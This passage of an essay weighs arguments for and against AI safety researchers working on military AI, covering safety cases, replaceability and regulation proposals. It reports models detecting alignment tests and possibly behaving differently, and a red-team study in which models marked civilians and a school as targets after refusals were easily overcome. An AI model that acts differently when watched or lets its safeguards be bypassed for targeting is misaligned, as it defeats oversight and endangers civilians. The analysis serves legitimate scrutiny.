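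A safety case for a military system works the same way. The Pentagon's own standard, MIL-STD-882, defines thresholds for acceptable risk. Software that identifies targets would need a safety case for a particular weapon and setting, since a system that works over open desert may fail in a town. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where authorities certify a specific design against specific requirements rather than vehicles in general.

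Khlaaf and Myers West find much looser standards in the frameworks that AI companies had published by early 2025. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "a robustness target set based on a safety case". They object that this is backwards, because a safety case should show that a system meets a target that came from elsewhere. If the company derives the target from its own case, the people who claim that the system is safe also decide how safe it has to be.

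Anthropic's version, an "affirmative case", is meant to support the claim that its models won't, on their own initiative, undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that the claim includes no number and that the company doesn't define "undermine" or "catastrophe". It is also about models in general, whereas an engineer would ask about a model's use in, say, a drone's targeting system. No amount of evidence could show that such a claim holds to a failure rate of one in 1,000.

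They make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organization can detect it and respond. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs and then adjusting its safeguards. The nearest equivalent in engineering is stress testing, which is done against the conditions of a particular use.

In their view, the vocabulary matters because armed forces have officials whose job is to manage risk, and to them "safety case" means something demanding. An official may take the term as a sign that a system complies with military standards and approve one that has only "a veneer of safety". The official relies on a technical term for reassurance, much as a legislator relies on a researcher's name.

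Khlaaf and Myers West cite as an example Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to create a framework for evaluating large general-purpose models in defence. They say that the task force tested general capabilities instead of using traditional safety methods, and that its work ended in a new office for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Meanwhile, the US Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations. They also cite Israel's use of general-purpose models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic.

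They show convincingly that the meaning changed, because they can quote the companies. Their claim about the effects of this change is much weaker. They name no official who approved a system because a safety researcher had used a familiar word loosely. Israel's military had its own reasons for adopting AI quickly, and nothing in their account suggests that it relied on an AI safety framework. They also quote the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, who dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and they blame the loosened meaning for making safety easy to dismiss. That may be so, but a government that scorns the word isn't relying on it much to appear respectable.

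### What a safety researcher could reply

AI safety researchers can reasonably dispute part of this. Khlaaf and Myers West treat worries about a model's aims as speculative and separate from safety proper. But a failure rate measured in testing is only informative if the system behaves the same way in use. If a model can detect a test and change its behaviour, its test results may be worthless, however carefully engineers have specified the setting. DARPA included this problem among the challenges for AI Forge. Alignment research might therefore be needed before anyone could write a traditional safety case for such a model.

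Khlaaf and Myers West could accept this and still say that a model whose tests nobody can trust should not be used in a weapon. Many safety researchers would probably agree. They disagree more about what to do in the meantime. A researcher at a company may think that a rough argument for a model's safety is better than none, while Khlaaf and Myers West think it is worse than none if it carries a respected name, because it may get the model approved.

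Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge one attempt to make safety cases for AI more rigorous, in which the safety engineer Ibrahim Habli and colleagues try to make general safety arguments easier to verify. They complain that it still contains no concrete thresholds and leaves "AI advisors" to judge what risk is acceptable. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to set the thresholds, so no researcher could fully satisfy them alone, and they admit that this process can take decades. Armed forces are unlikely to wait that long, so researchers have some reason to help with interim standards, though critics could reasonably demand that nobody call those standards safety cases.

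### Telling washing from constraint

Wagner's conditions fit a company's ethics policy better than they fit a research programme. Together with the other cases, though, they suggest what to look for when an armed force says that safety researchers are involved.

Whether safety research serves as ethics-washing depends most on whether a bad result can stop a deployment. A nuclear regulator can reject a weak safety case. Academic members of the Partnership on AI could object to a statement but couldn't block it. Researchers don't need to hold the veto themselves, as long as someone has to act on their findings.

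Publication comes next, because it lets outsiders judge the work itself. A secret finding may still make a weapon safer, but the public can judge it only by the reputation of the people involved, which is what worries critics of legitimization. Armed forces have good reasons to keep some weaknesses secret, so a fair version of the test would accept an independent reviewer with access to the secret parts.

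The sponsor also shouldn't decide alone how safe is safe enough. An office that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can pass almost anything. Starr worried about this, and the concern applies as much to a safety researcher who sets the threshold as to a general.

The last test is whether the sponsor has ever lost anything because of a safety finding. A cancelled project or an expensive delay is better evidence than any statement of principles. The Partnership's concession on risk scores fails this test because the member companies lost nothing by making it. The autonomous weapons programmes that the US military has cancelled count only if safety findings led to the decision. A new programme can't have such a record yet, so it would be unfair to hold the lack of one against it.

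Most basic research would do badly on these tests. An interpretability paper can't stop a deployment even when a charity funds it, and nobody calls that ethics-washing. The tests make sense only when applied to a claim that someone bases on the research, for instance that a weapon needs no outside review because safety experts are working on it.

AICRAFT gives researchers no means of stopping anything. If a pilot showed that a kind of model was too unreliable for military use, the terms AE Studio announced would not oblige the Pentagon to change its plans. Participants will get a final report, but that is not a promise to publish. DARPA set the goal and decides which pilots continue. The project is also so new and cheap that its sponsor has hardly had a chance to lose anything by it.

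AICRAFT doesn't constrain military AI, but it isn't ethics-washing, because AE Studio never presented the pilots as a constraint. It advertised them as a way to test risky ideas. The charge would become fair if a Pentagon official answered a demand for binding rules by pointing out that alignment researchers were already involved.

AI Forge does better on publication because its licences are open, but worse on thresholds. DARPA has already decided that the risks of systems that keep learning after deployment are worth taking, and a researcher who accepts a grant to make those systems more secure will be working under that decision.

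## The case that refusing leaves the field to others

In a comment, the science journalist Mordechai Rorvig compared AICRAFT to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. AE Studio's long reply was mostly about what would happen if other researchers took his advice.

### AE Studio's reply

AE Studio asked Rorvig to imagine a world in which alignment researchers refuse all work funded by the Department of War. The department would still build AI systems, AE Studio said, but with whatever alignment methods the remaining people could produce, which would be "fewer and worse ones". By this argument, Rorvig would have helped bring about the outcome he was trying to prevent.

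AE Studio called this a matter of differential technological development, the idea that when nobody can stop a technology, people should try to finish its protective parts before its dangerous ones. Competition pushes companies and governments to build more powerful AI whether or not alignment researchers take part, so if those researchers withdraw, only the protective part slows down.

AE Studio also argued that armed forces are unusually good customers for alignment research because they can't deploy a system that pursues hidden objectives or behaves unpredictably when conditions change. The department therefore has both a reason to solve the problem and the money to do it.

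Rorvig had said that AI needs firm moral principles, such as peace and lawful behaviour, as well as alignment to a military's wishes. AE Studio was too quick to dismiss this as a wish rather than a technical proposal, since Anthropic already uses a written constitution to give its models values of their own. A better objection would have been that the Pentagon wouldn't want a pacifist model. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

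The claim that the Pentagon will build AI anyway is hard to dispute, and none of the plans below depends on alignment researchers agreeing to help. In the same strategy, the Secretary of War orders an "AI-first" force, promises leading models to three million civilian and military staff, and wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. In June the White House committed the government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay". Ondrejka (2026) welcomes this policy in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*. By the autumn the Pentagon had a Super Intelligence Office, whose mission is an "SI-First" military, according to a press release reposted by Soldier Systems (2026).

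The claim that refusing leaves the field to others is weaker for AE Studio's own project, AICRAFT, which exists to test alignment researchers' ideas and could not run without them. If they refused, the weapons programmes would continue, but the Pentagon would have one fewer safety project to show anyone who asked about those programmes. Critics who worry that researchers lend the military credibility would see that as a reason to refuse.

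### Do armed forces want reliable AI?

AE Studio sells to government customers, so its view of what armed forces need isn't disinterested. But CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument in more detail. (The paper had funding from Coefficient Giving, which also pays for a good deal of AI safety research.)

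Engineers can check ordinary military software by tracing its rules, though they sometimes miss errors. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. A neural network has no such rules to trace, because it learns its behaviour from examples. CNAS describes a program that researchers trained to reach a coin at the end of an obstacle course. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the program succeeded by learning to go right instead of learning to find the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still went right.

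A targeting system could make the same kind of mistake, and making it more capable might only make it better at finding the wrong targets. CNAS thinks such failures are more likely in war, because conditions change quickly and the enemy tries to disrupt the system. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so their results may reveal little about how they would behave in use. In certain alignment tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor.

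Armed forces therefore have good reason to want alignment research, but they may not act on it. Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) complain in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, published in the Wall Street Journal, that American defence procurement "treats alignment as an afterthought". Judd Rosenblatt is AE Studio's chief executive and Cameron Berg is one of its research directors. Their piece appeared a few months before AE Studio told Rorvig about the Pentagon's incentive to solve alignment. They wanted the Pentagon to require alignment research in its major AI contracts, which would hardly be necessary if that incentive were enough.

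The January strategy counts more strongly against AE Studio's argument. In it, the Secretary writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He would not need to tell armed forces to accept that risk if they couldn't deploy unreliable AI. He also lists testing and certification among the areas in which officials must eliminate "blockers", and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Scharre (2026), an executive at CNAS, approves of the focus on speed but says that the processes for checking AI will need to catch up.

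A participant can reply that a department in such a hurry needs safety researchers all the more. That seems right, but the department also seems less likely to listen to them. The military can also influence researchers. In its report on AI Forge, DARPA (2026) says that a focus on security and reliability helps to steer the wider AI community towards capabilities that national security needs.

### Welsh and the battlefield robots

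The argument is older than large language models. Scoop's *Roboticist Says Robots Could Save Lives, To Talk On Campus* (2015) reports that the roboticist Ron Arkin was due to lecture at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand in March 2015. He believed that robots could save soldiers' lives in war and ultimately reduce civilian casualties. That August, after more than 2,400 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, Sean Welsh, a doctoral student at Canterbury, explained in The Conversation why he hadn't.

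The letter's signatories feared an arms race and worried that military uses would tarnish their field. Welsh (2015), in *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, replied that AI was "born tarnished", since Alan Turing did his wartime work for signals intelligence at Bletchley Park, and that the AI arms race began in the 1940s and never stopped. He also noted that the letter did not oppose defensive weapons, and suspected that campaigners had taken into account how many countries had already spent billions on them.

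In *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, a notice on the website Robohub, Hamacher (2015) sums up the argument: if military robots are inevitable, researchers should make them ethical instead of calling for an ineffective ban. Welsh's history doesn't establish that they are inevitable. Armed forces have used computers since the 1940s, but that doesn't show that they must let computers choose whom to attack.

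Welsh took the objections to autonomous weapons seriously and thought the letter had missed several. Robots may be unable to tell a fighter from a civilian, or to judge whether killing a valuable target is worth the likely deaths of bystanders. There may be nobody to hold responsible for what they do. They may make war easier to start. Some people also think that a machine should never make the decision to kill. Welsh argued that AI researchers were the right people to work on these problems, and that they should study the Australian Defence Force's manual on the law of war, find out which of a soldier's duties a machine could perform, and let governments make policy from experimental data.

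This plan is a good way to test some of the objections. Researchers can measure how often a system mistakes a civilian for a fighter, and a bad result would give campaigners strong evidence for a ban, although Welsh's own response to failure was to design a better machine. But an experiment can't show whether machines ought to decide to kill. Success would also make one problem worse, because better robots would make war easier to wage for the side that has them. Welsh's plan also doesn't require an army to fund the research.

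### A reluctant case from inside OpenAI

Days after OpenAI announced its agreement with the Department of War, Boaz Barak, one of its researchers, wrote about the deal on his blog. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Barak (2026) says he speaks only for himself, but he writes of "our deal" and "our models". A community wiki's page, *Boaz Barak*, lists him as a member of OpenAI's alignment team.

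Barak would rather AI companies worked on science, healthcare and education before anything to do with weapons or spying. "If someone has to do it," he writes, "I'd prefer it not to be my own company." He argues that OpenAI's deal, and the publicity around it, gave safety researchers a chance to work on a danger they had neglected. He doesn't argue that somebody worse would have taken the contract.

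That danger is the use of AI against democracy. Authoritarian governments have needed many people to spy on citizens, and people sometimes leak or disobey, but AI agents might do neither. Barak imagines a US tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Even a well-aligned agent might carry out its audit without knowing why its superiors had chosen that person, because, unlike a human official who reads the news, it has only the information in its task. Aligning each agent therefore wouldn't be enough, and somebody would have to monitor how the agents were being used overall.

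According to Barak, the contract bars using OpenAI's models to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to direct lethal autonomous weapons. The deal excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for now. OpenAI can build in its own safeguards and place engineers with the customer. Barak wants the industry to treat mass surveillance as it treats bioweapons and cyberattacks, by measuring the risk with tests and reporting publicly on at least the process.

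He admits that a large model in a data centre was never likely to fly a killer drone, because such drones must keep working when the enemy jams their communications. The clause on autonomous weapons therefore gave up very little. He accepts that the models may one day help people select targets, which he calls "a very heavy burden", and he says it is too soon to declare victory.

Barak also welcomes the attention that OpenAI's contract received. People parsed every published word of it, whereas Anthropic's earlier contract had attracted relatively little attention. If he is right, a well-known company's involvement can bring a programme more scrutiny, the opposite of what critics of legitimization expect. But the attention came during Anthropic's quarrel with the department, so Anthropic's refusal probably helped create the scrutiny that Barak hoped to use.

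One reader commenting on Barak's post doubted that the Pentagon would act in good faith and warned that it could lawfully try to get round OpenAI's safeguards. Barak replied that mass surveillance would require the Pentagon to get round them many times without anyone noticing, though he agreed that OpenAI needed to measure the risk. A second reader was more worried that a request serving mass surveillance can look like ordinary data analysis. This reader thought that if the Pentagon did intend lawful mass surveillance, even 50 per cent confidence in OpenAI's ability to prevent it would be a big stretch.

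Elsewhere in the comments, Barak saw no inherent incentive for a government to deploy unreliable weapons, but said that any government can have an incentive to spy on people to stay in power. This limits AE Studio's argument, because a military's need for reliability may protect against AI that disobeys orders, but not against officials who use AI to carry out bad ones.

### The argument in steps

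AE Studio, Welsh and Barak differ in what they emphasize, but a complete case for taking part would need something like the following premises.

1. Armed forces will build and use AI whether or not safety researchers help. This is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is strong in the American case.
2. If safety researchers refuse, the people who replace them will do less safety work or do it worse. This is empirical too. AE Studio's main support for it is that the United States has far fewer alignment researchers than machine-learning engineers.
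3. Armed forces will act on what safety researchers find. This is also empirical, and the January strategy gives reason to doubt it.
4. Military AI that does what its operators intend causes less harm than military AI that doesn't. This is partly empirical, but it also depends on what one thinks of the operators' intentions.
5. The benefit of the safety work is greater than the harm researchers do by lending the programme their good name. The size of each effect is an empirical matter, while weighing one against the other takes a value judgement.
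6. Researchers should do whatever has the better consequences. This is a moral claim, and someone who refuses on principle can reject it.

Armed forces may respond to better safety methods by taking more risks, so making military AI more reliable may not reduce harm, even though nobody wants a drone that attacks the wrong people. One commenter on Barak's post argued that AI companies have already done this. In his view, they know how much risk they will tolerate, so when researchers give them a better alignment technique, they speed up until the risk is back at that level. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which he thinks made the race between companies worse. Rorvig suspected something similar of armed forces, and asked what military alignment was for, if not to let them build AI as dangerous as possible.

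People who favour military alignment research partly agree. CNAS expects that officials would give more access and authority to AI systems they trusted more. Rosenblatt and Berg say that alignment research makes AI more capable, and recommend it as a way to win the race with China. Readers who trust the American military will see this as an added benefit, but readers like Rorvig will see it as a harm, perhaps one large enough to cancel the research's benefits. The commenter's history of the AI companies is only an assertion, but the Pentagon has announced that it prefers speed to alignment, so it might well use any gain in safety to go faster.

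AE Studio, Welsh and Barak also say almost nothing about the harm a researcher might do by lending a programme their good name. AE Studio told Rorvig that the only question that mattered was whether the research, if successful, would make a catastrophe less likely. A researcher could answer yes without considering how their presence affects the programme's standing.

### Replaceability on both sides

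People usually apply the thought that "someone else would do it anyway" to one side of the question only. A simple formula applies it to both:

net effect = (1 − r_w)B − (1 − r_n)C

Here B is the benefit of the safety work and C is the harm from lending credibility to the programme. If the researcher refused, a replacement would supply a share r_w of the work and a share r_n of the credibility. Both shares run from 0 (none replaced) to 1 (all replaced). Multiplying B by 1 − r_w and C by 1 − r_n leaves only the benefit and harm that depend on this researcher's decision. A positive result favours taking part and a negative one favours refusing.

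Suppose that B is 10 and C is 6. These numbers are invented, and so are the shares in the table.

| Share of work replaced (r_w) | Share of credibility replaced (r_n) | Benefit that depends on the researcher | Harm that depends on the researcher | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4.8 | −2.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 1.2 | +6.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 |

The negative result might describe a famous professor who joins a programme to do fairly ordinary work. Another engineer could do most of it, but the Pentagon would struggle to find someone else with as good a reputation. The large positive result might describe an obscure specialist with a rare skill. Nobody outside the programme has heard of her, so she adds little more legitimacy than the next recruit would, but most of her work would go undone without her. The programme's potential benefit and harm are the same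 in both cases, yet the professor should refuse and the specialist should accept.

When both shares are 0.9, the researcher's decision hardly matters. Whenever the two shares are equal, replaceability lowers the stakes but doesn't change which choice is better, since that depends only on whether B is larger than C. "They'd find somebody else" is therefore a reason to accept or refuse only if the replacement would match the researcher more closely in skill than in reputation, or the reverse.

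Participants therefore need to show that their safety work is hard to replace, and critics need to show that the participants' reputations are hard to replace. AE Studio took a step toward showing the former when it asked for AICRAFT ideas that would otherwise go untested. CNAS supports the participants' case more generally by arguing that competition leads AI companies to underinvest in alignment. If so, fewer people are available to take the place of a researcher who refuses. But the same scarcity makes a well-known alignment researcher's reputation hard to replace, so participants who stress it also strengthen the critics' case.

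In the formula, B could be negative if an army uses every gain in safety to go faster, and C could be negative if a famous name attracts scrutiny, as Barak hoped. The shares also depend on what other people do. The professor was right to refuse only because someone else would have supplied 80 per cent of the work. If every likely replacement also refused, both shares would fall to zero, the formula would give 10 − 6 = 4, and the professor's refusal would do more harm than good. That calculation assumes, as AE Studio does, that the programme would go ahead anyway, so it leaves out the effect of a refusal large enough to delay or change the programme.

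## The case for working on military AI without working for armed forces

The replaceability formula compares taking part with doing nothing. A researcher who turns the Pentagon down might instead spend the year explaining to legislators how targeting software fails. If she is easy to replace, so that taking part is only slightly better than doing nothing, even a modest contribution of that kind is a reason to refuse. The obscure specialist with a rare skill would need a much better alternative to justify refusing.

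Such help is in demand. The AI Now Institute says that unproven claims about military AI have gone unchallenged largely because courts, legislatures and rule-making bodies lack expertise. Some specialists already write for legislators. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, asks Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. In September 2026, critics told a hearing in Washington that AI may pick targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

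Having an audience doesn't guarantee influence. In September 2025, a global commission of experts published advice for international summits on military AI, including a recommendation to bar AI from authorizing nuclear strikes. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, compares advocating such ideas now to "screaming into the void".

### Better weapons and more wars

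Two papers by a group based mainly at Harvard make the fullest case for AI researchers to get involved in the rules for military AI. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) presented the first, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

They argue that a government that attacks a weaker country with machines loses fewer of its own soldiers, so it faces less opposition at home. Between equally strong powers, small clashes become easier to start, and some may grow into larger wars. A weaker country that can't inflict losses on the battlefield may turn to terrorism or assassination. With fewer soldiers present, journalists and civilian leaders will also find it harder to learn about war crimes.

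Simmons-Edler and colleagues generously assume that autonomous weapons obey basic military ethics and harm no more civilians than conventional forces do. Even then, the danger remains, and they say it grows as the weapons improve. Suppose a typical war kills 10,000 people and better weapons halve that number. If governments then fight three wars instead of one, 15,000 people die.

This is a problem for the case for taking part, which depends on reliable military AI causing less harm than unreliable military AI. A safety researcher could make every war less deadly and still increase total deaths by making wars more frequent. But nobody knows how many more wars there would be if fighting them meant fewer casualties. Simmons-Edler and colleagues rely on historical parallels, in which dominance in a new military technology sometimes led to more small conflicts and terrorism. Heavy losses didn't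 stop Russia from fighting in Ukraine for years, so fear of casualties restrains some governments much less than others.

Their second worry is that once governments see AI knowledge as a source of military power, they may censor publications, monitor researchers and restrict work with foreign colleagues. The group wants universities and companies to declare publicly how much military collaboration they will accept. It also asks governments to keep substantial numbers of people on the battlefield, publish detailed reports on autonomous weapons and let watchdogs into the command centres that run them. It opposes restrictions on basic AI research and civilian hardware, and expects such restrictions to be futile.

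### A definition based on behaviour

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators have been using the wrong definitions. The American definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is so broad that critics say it could cover naval mines. Another influential definition covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, which excludes nearly everything in use.

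They propose extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria. First, the system can't function without machine learning or similar AI methods, and those methods introduce risks of their own, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or performing worse in unfamiliar places. Second, at least one function that needs AI has some autonomy in deciding or advising on the use of lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it.

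This differs from the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s that hunts for radar and crashes into it, fits the usual definition because it selects and attacks targets without further human help. But its simple tracking is predictable, so it fails the first criterion. The Bumblebee drone meets both criteria, as does software that uses a neural network to recommend targets to a commander, even though the commander gives the order. AI that schedules fuel deliveries fails the second criterion.

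Someone still has to judge whether a system carries the risks in the first criterion, and a government that wants to avoid oversight could deny that it does. Simmons-Edler and colleagues see this as work for AI researchers, who would help set performance thresholds, look for likely failures and examine claims about what a system can do. For example, a researcher might point out that a targeting model trained in forests needs new tests before an army uses it in a desert.

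Two of their five proposals are bans. One would bar AI from ever making nuclear launch decisions, even with human oversight, and have governments ban or tightly limit AI advice on nuclear strategy. The other would forbid AI systems that command human soldiers, because they think people trust fluent machines too readily. For other systems, they want international testing standards, which a voluntary group of states would write and keep revising. They prefer this to a treaty because the technology changes quickly.

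Fourth, they propose rules on when civilian AI becomes a legitimate military target. Under the Geneva Conventions, an enemy may attack a civilian object that makes an effective contribution to military action, and the group fears that universities, companies or even individual researchers could qualify if someone turns their work into weapons. Finally, they want institutions to disclose military funding, keep civilian and military work apart, and let students join classified research only if they clearly choose to. Those measures would make military work slower to become routine in a department.

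Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that researchers who want to shape policy must engage with military actors, and one of the group, Paul Lushenko, works at the US Army War College. Their programme is open to people who refuse military employment, but the group doesn't argue that researchers should refuse it.

### Asking whether military AI could ever be safe

AI Now's programme is less accommodating. The institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West wrote their critique of loosened safety terms, asks whether AI-enabled military systems could ever be safe and secure, and under what conditions.

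It breaks this into four questions. Can anyone show that a system meets the standard for safety-critical equipment when used for the purpose its makers claim? Can independent assessors check the system when companies keep their methods secret and nobody has defined the use or the acceptable risk? Can engineers protect it against new kinds of attack? And can export and import controls still protect sensitive military data when armed forces use general-purpose models?

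The AI Now Institute says that no evidence currently supports answering yes to many of these questions. It treats this as a strong reason for a moratorium on military uses of AI until someone supplies rigorous evidence. That conclusion depends on who bears the burden of proof. Armed forces may hold favourable test results that they haven't published, so the lack of public evidence doesn't establish that the systems fail. But it leaves the public with no reason to believe they work, and for a weapon that seems a fair reason to put the burden on the armed forces.

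Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, told Democracy Now! about later work that examines each step of the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Her team studies how the AI fails at each step and how one system's errors affect the next. The work covers older image-recognition systems as well as chatbots. In 2026 Khlaaf complained that arguments over the red lines in Anthropic's and OpenAI's Pentagon negotiations were hiding the main problem, which she says is that generative AI is too inaccurate for targeting. An employee of either company would find it hard to make that criticism in public.

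### Testing commercial models on military targets

AI companies test their models for many dangers before release, but *Testing the Limits* (2026), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, points out that those tests omit international law and military decision support. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), from Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, covers a small part of that gap. Two Vals researchers, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, tested 14 models from eight developers, a count given in EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

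The researchers ran three exercises. In the first, they built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers and armoured vehicles as well as civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. They saved almost 200 views from three kinds of drone and asked the models to mark military targets. In the second, the models reported whether people were visible in a series of drone images. If a model reported people, the researchers showed it the results of a strike. In the third, the models marked and ranked targets in real satellite images of Minab, in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. An American strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

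NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* and IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* report these results from the drone scenes when the researchers simply asked.

| Model | Developer | Responses that marked at least one target |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 78% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 78% |
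| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6% |

The percentages measure willingness to help, so correctly marking a tank counts the same as marking an ambulance. Models often marked ambulances, civilians and surrendering soldiers, and in one scene Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians. Low percentages aren't very reassuring, because the researchers found refusals easy to overcome. After they overcame them, GPT-6 Astra marked a target in 92 per cent of responses. No automatic filter blocked any of their requests.

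Opus 5.5 marked the school on the satellite images in 22 of 32 trials (69 per cent), while OpenAI's models never did when asked plainly. With so few trials, the true rate for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from about half to four-fifths. US forces have reportedly used Claude for targeting in the war with Iran, but the experiment does not show that Claude had any part in choosing the school.

Vals also compared generations of models and found that Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 per cent of satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 per cent. The researchers link the increase to Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which they read as dropping an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. That is a plausible guess, but much else changes between two models. For xAI's Grok, the rate fell from 44 to 13 per cent.

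Vals told the companies about its findings on 1 November and waited two weeks before publishing. One company called the problem one of the most serious gaps in its safeguards, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both promised more protection. Anthropic said it had begun that work before the report, so the report may not have prompted it.

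Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* (2026) reports that in September the company had announced new filters against surveillance and weapons development. Those filters may have covered different requests, but only an outside test showed how much was still getting through.

### What outsiders can't see

Someone who works for the military can object that Vals tested the wrong thing. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* notes that it examined commercial models rather than those that companies might supply to armed forces. Vals also says that it didn't evaluate targeting accuracy or real American military workflows. The Pentagon wants models without the usual limits on use, so a refusal by the public version is weak evidence of how the military one would behave. The mistake over the school is stronger evidence, because removing a model's restrictions doesn't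 make it better at recognizing a school.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues answer the problem of secrecy by having outsiders help set the standard and governments do the testing. Outsiders can help decide what a targeting system must be able to do without learning how any particular weapon works, and each government's staff can then check its own weapons. This gives the public a standard but no way of knowing whether a weapon met it. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. If so, even people with full access may have few results to examine.

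People outside the armed forces can also study what happens after an attack. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. He reports that civilian harm rose after AI was introduced into targeting and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it. Harm can rise for other reasons, so this doesn't show that AI caused the increase, but it weakens the claim that AI had made the strikes safer.

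The objection still has force before a weapon is used. A safety case has to cover a specific use and setting, and outsiders can't know these if the weapon is secret. Congress could give independent specialists security clearances and have them report to it. They would see the weapon without working for the people who want to deploy it, although they would depend on Congress to act on what they found.

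### Does regulation give up on a ban?

People who refuse military work may have a different complaint, that anyone who writes rules for a weapon has already accepted it. The 2024 paper gives good grounds for this complaint. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that ideally nobody would develop such weapons, but they assume that governments won't ban them. They say the time for discussing full bans "seems increasingly in the past" and that the conversation should turn to responsible development.

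The best reply is that a ban needs much of the same expertise. Negotiators have to say which systems they are forbidding, and a definition based on behaviour could help them cover a system that its maker calls mere decision support. Governments also need ways to tell whether others are complying. Technical work can also lead to calls for prohibition, such as AI Now's call for a moratorium and the 2025 paper's proposed bans on AI in nuclear launches and in command of soldiers. A researcher working under DARPA's decision on systems that keep learning after deployment does not have comparable freedom to call for prohibition.

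That reply works for definitions and tests, but less well for the voluntary group of states, which would be a responsible-use framework that scientists help write. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect membership to bring "legitimacy", and some of that would come from the scientists. A researcher can therefore make military AI more respectable without taking military money.

The judgment that the time for bans has passed is also a political forecast, and machine-learning researchers have no special authority on politics. A researcher who prefers a ban can help write test standards and still say that a ban would be better. The 2024 paper does state that preference, but a diplomat could quote the end of the same paragraph to argue against a ban.

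## Do researchers' reputations make military programmes more acceptable?

A researcher's reputation helps an armed force only if someone whose opinion matters thinks better of a programme because the researcher has joined. Critics tend to assume this happens, while participants tend to ignore the question. American physicists debated this question openly in the 1980s, when the Pentagon offered them money for missile defence and thousands turned it down.

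President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to destroy nuclear missiles in flight, in 1983. Most people called it Star Wars because some of the proposed weapons were lasers and particle beams in space. In 1984 the office running SDI created a branch to fund speculative research, much of it in universities, and chose James Ionson, an astrophysicist from NASA, to lead it.

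### What Ionson told the universities

In March 1985 Ionson briefed 240 academics from 124 institutions on the research he wanted to fund. *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* (Physics Today, 1985) reports that, at a meeting of university researchers that month, he claimed that academics who took part in SDI would add "prestige and credibility" to it and influence Congress to fund it more generously. Paul Gray, the president of MIT, objected that this was a manipulative way of getting the university's endorsement without asking for it, and said the university would "not be so used".

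Ionson denied having any such plan. In *SDI director says Soviets have shield*, an interview for the University of Michigan's student newspaper, Becker (1985) asked him about a similar quotation, that his office was "trying to sell something to Congress". Ionson said he had been misquoted and had meant that he wanted to show Congress good ideas that other people dismissed as crackpot, not to win political support for SDI. In 1988, shortly before he left the job, a reporter asked him whether his programme had been founded partly to win support on campuses. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that he replied, "That's garbage, absolute garbage."

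Gray's version is second-hand, and Ionson's denials are what one would expect from an official in his position, so neither establishes what Ionson intended. A book reviewer in the Los Angeles Times (1987) treats scientific respectability, especially in Congress, as one of the programme's aims, but may only have been repeating what critics said.

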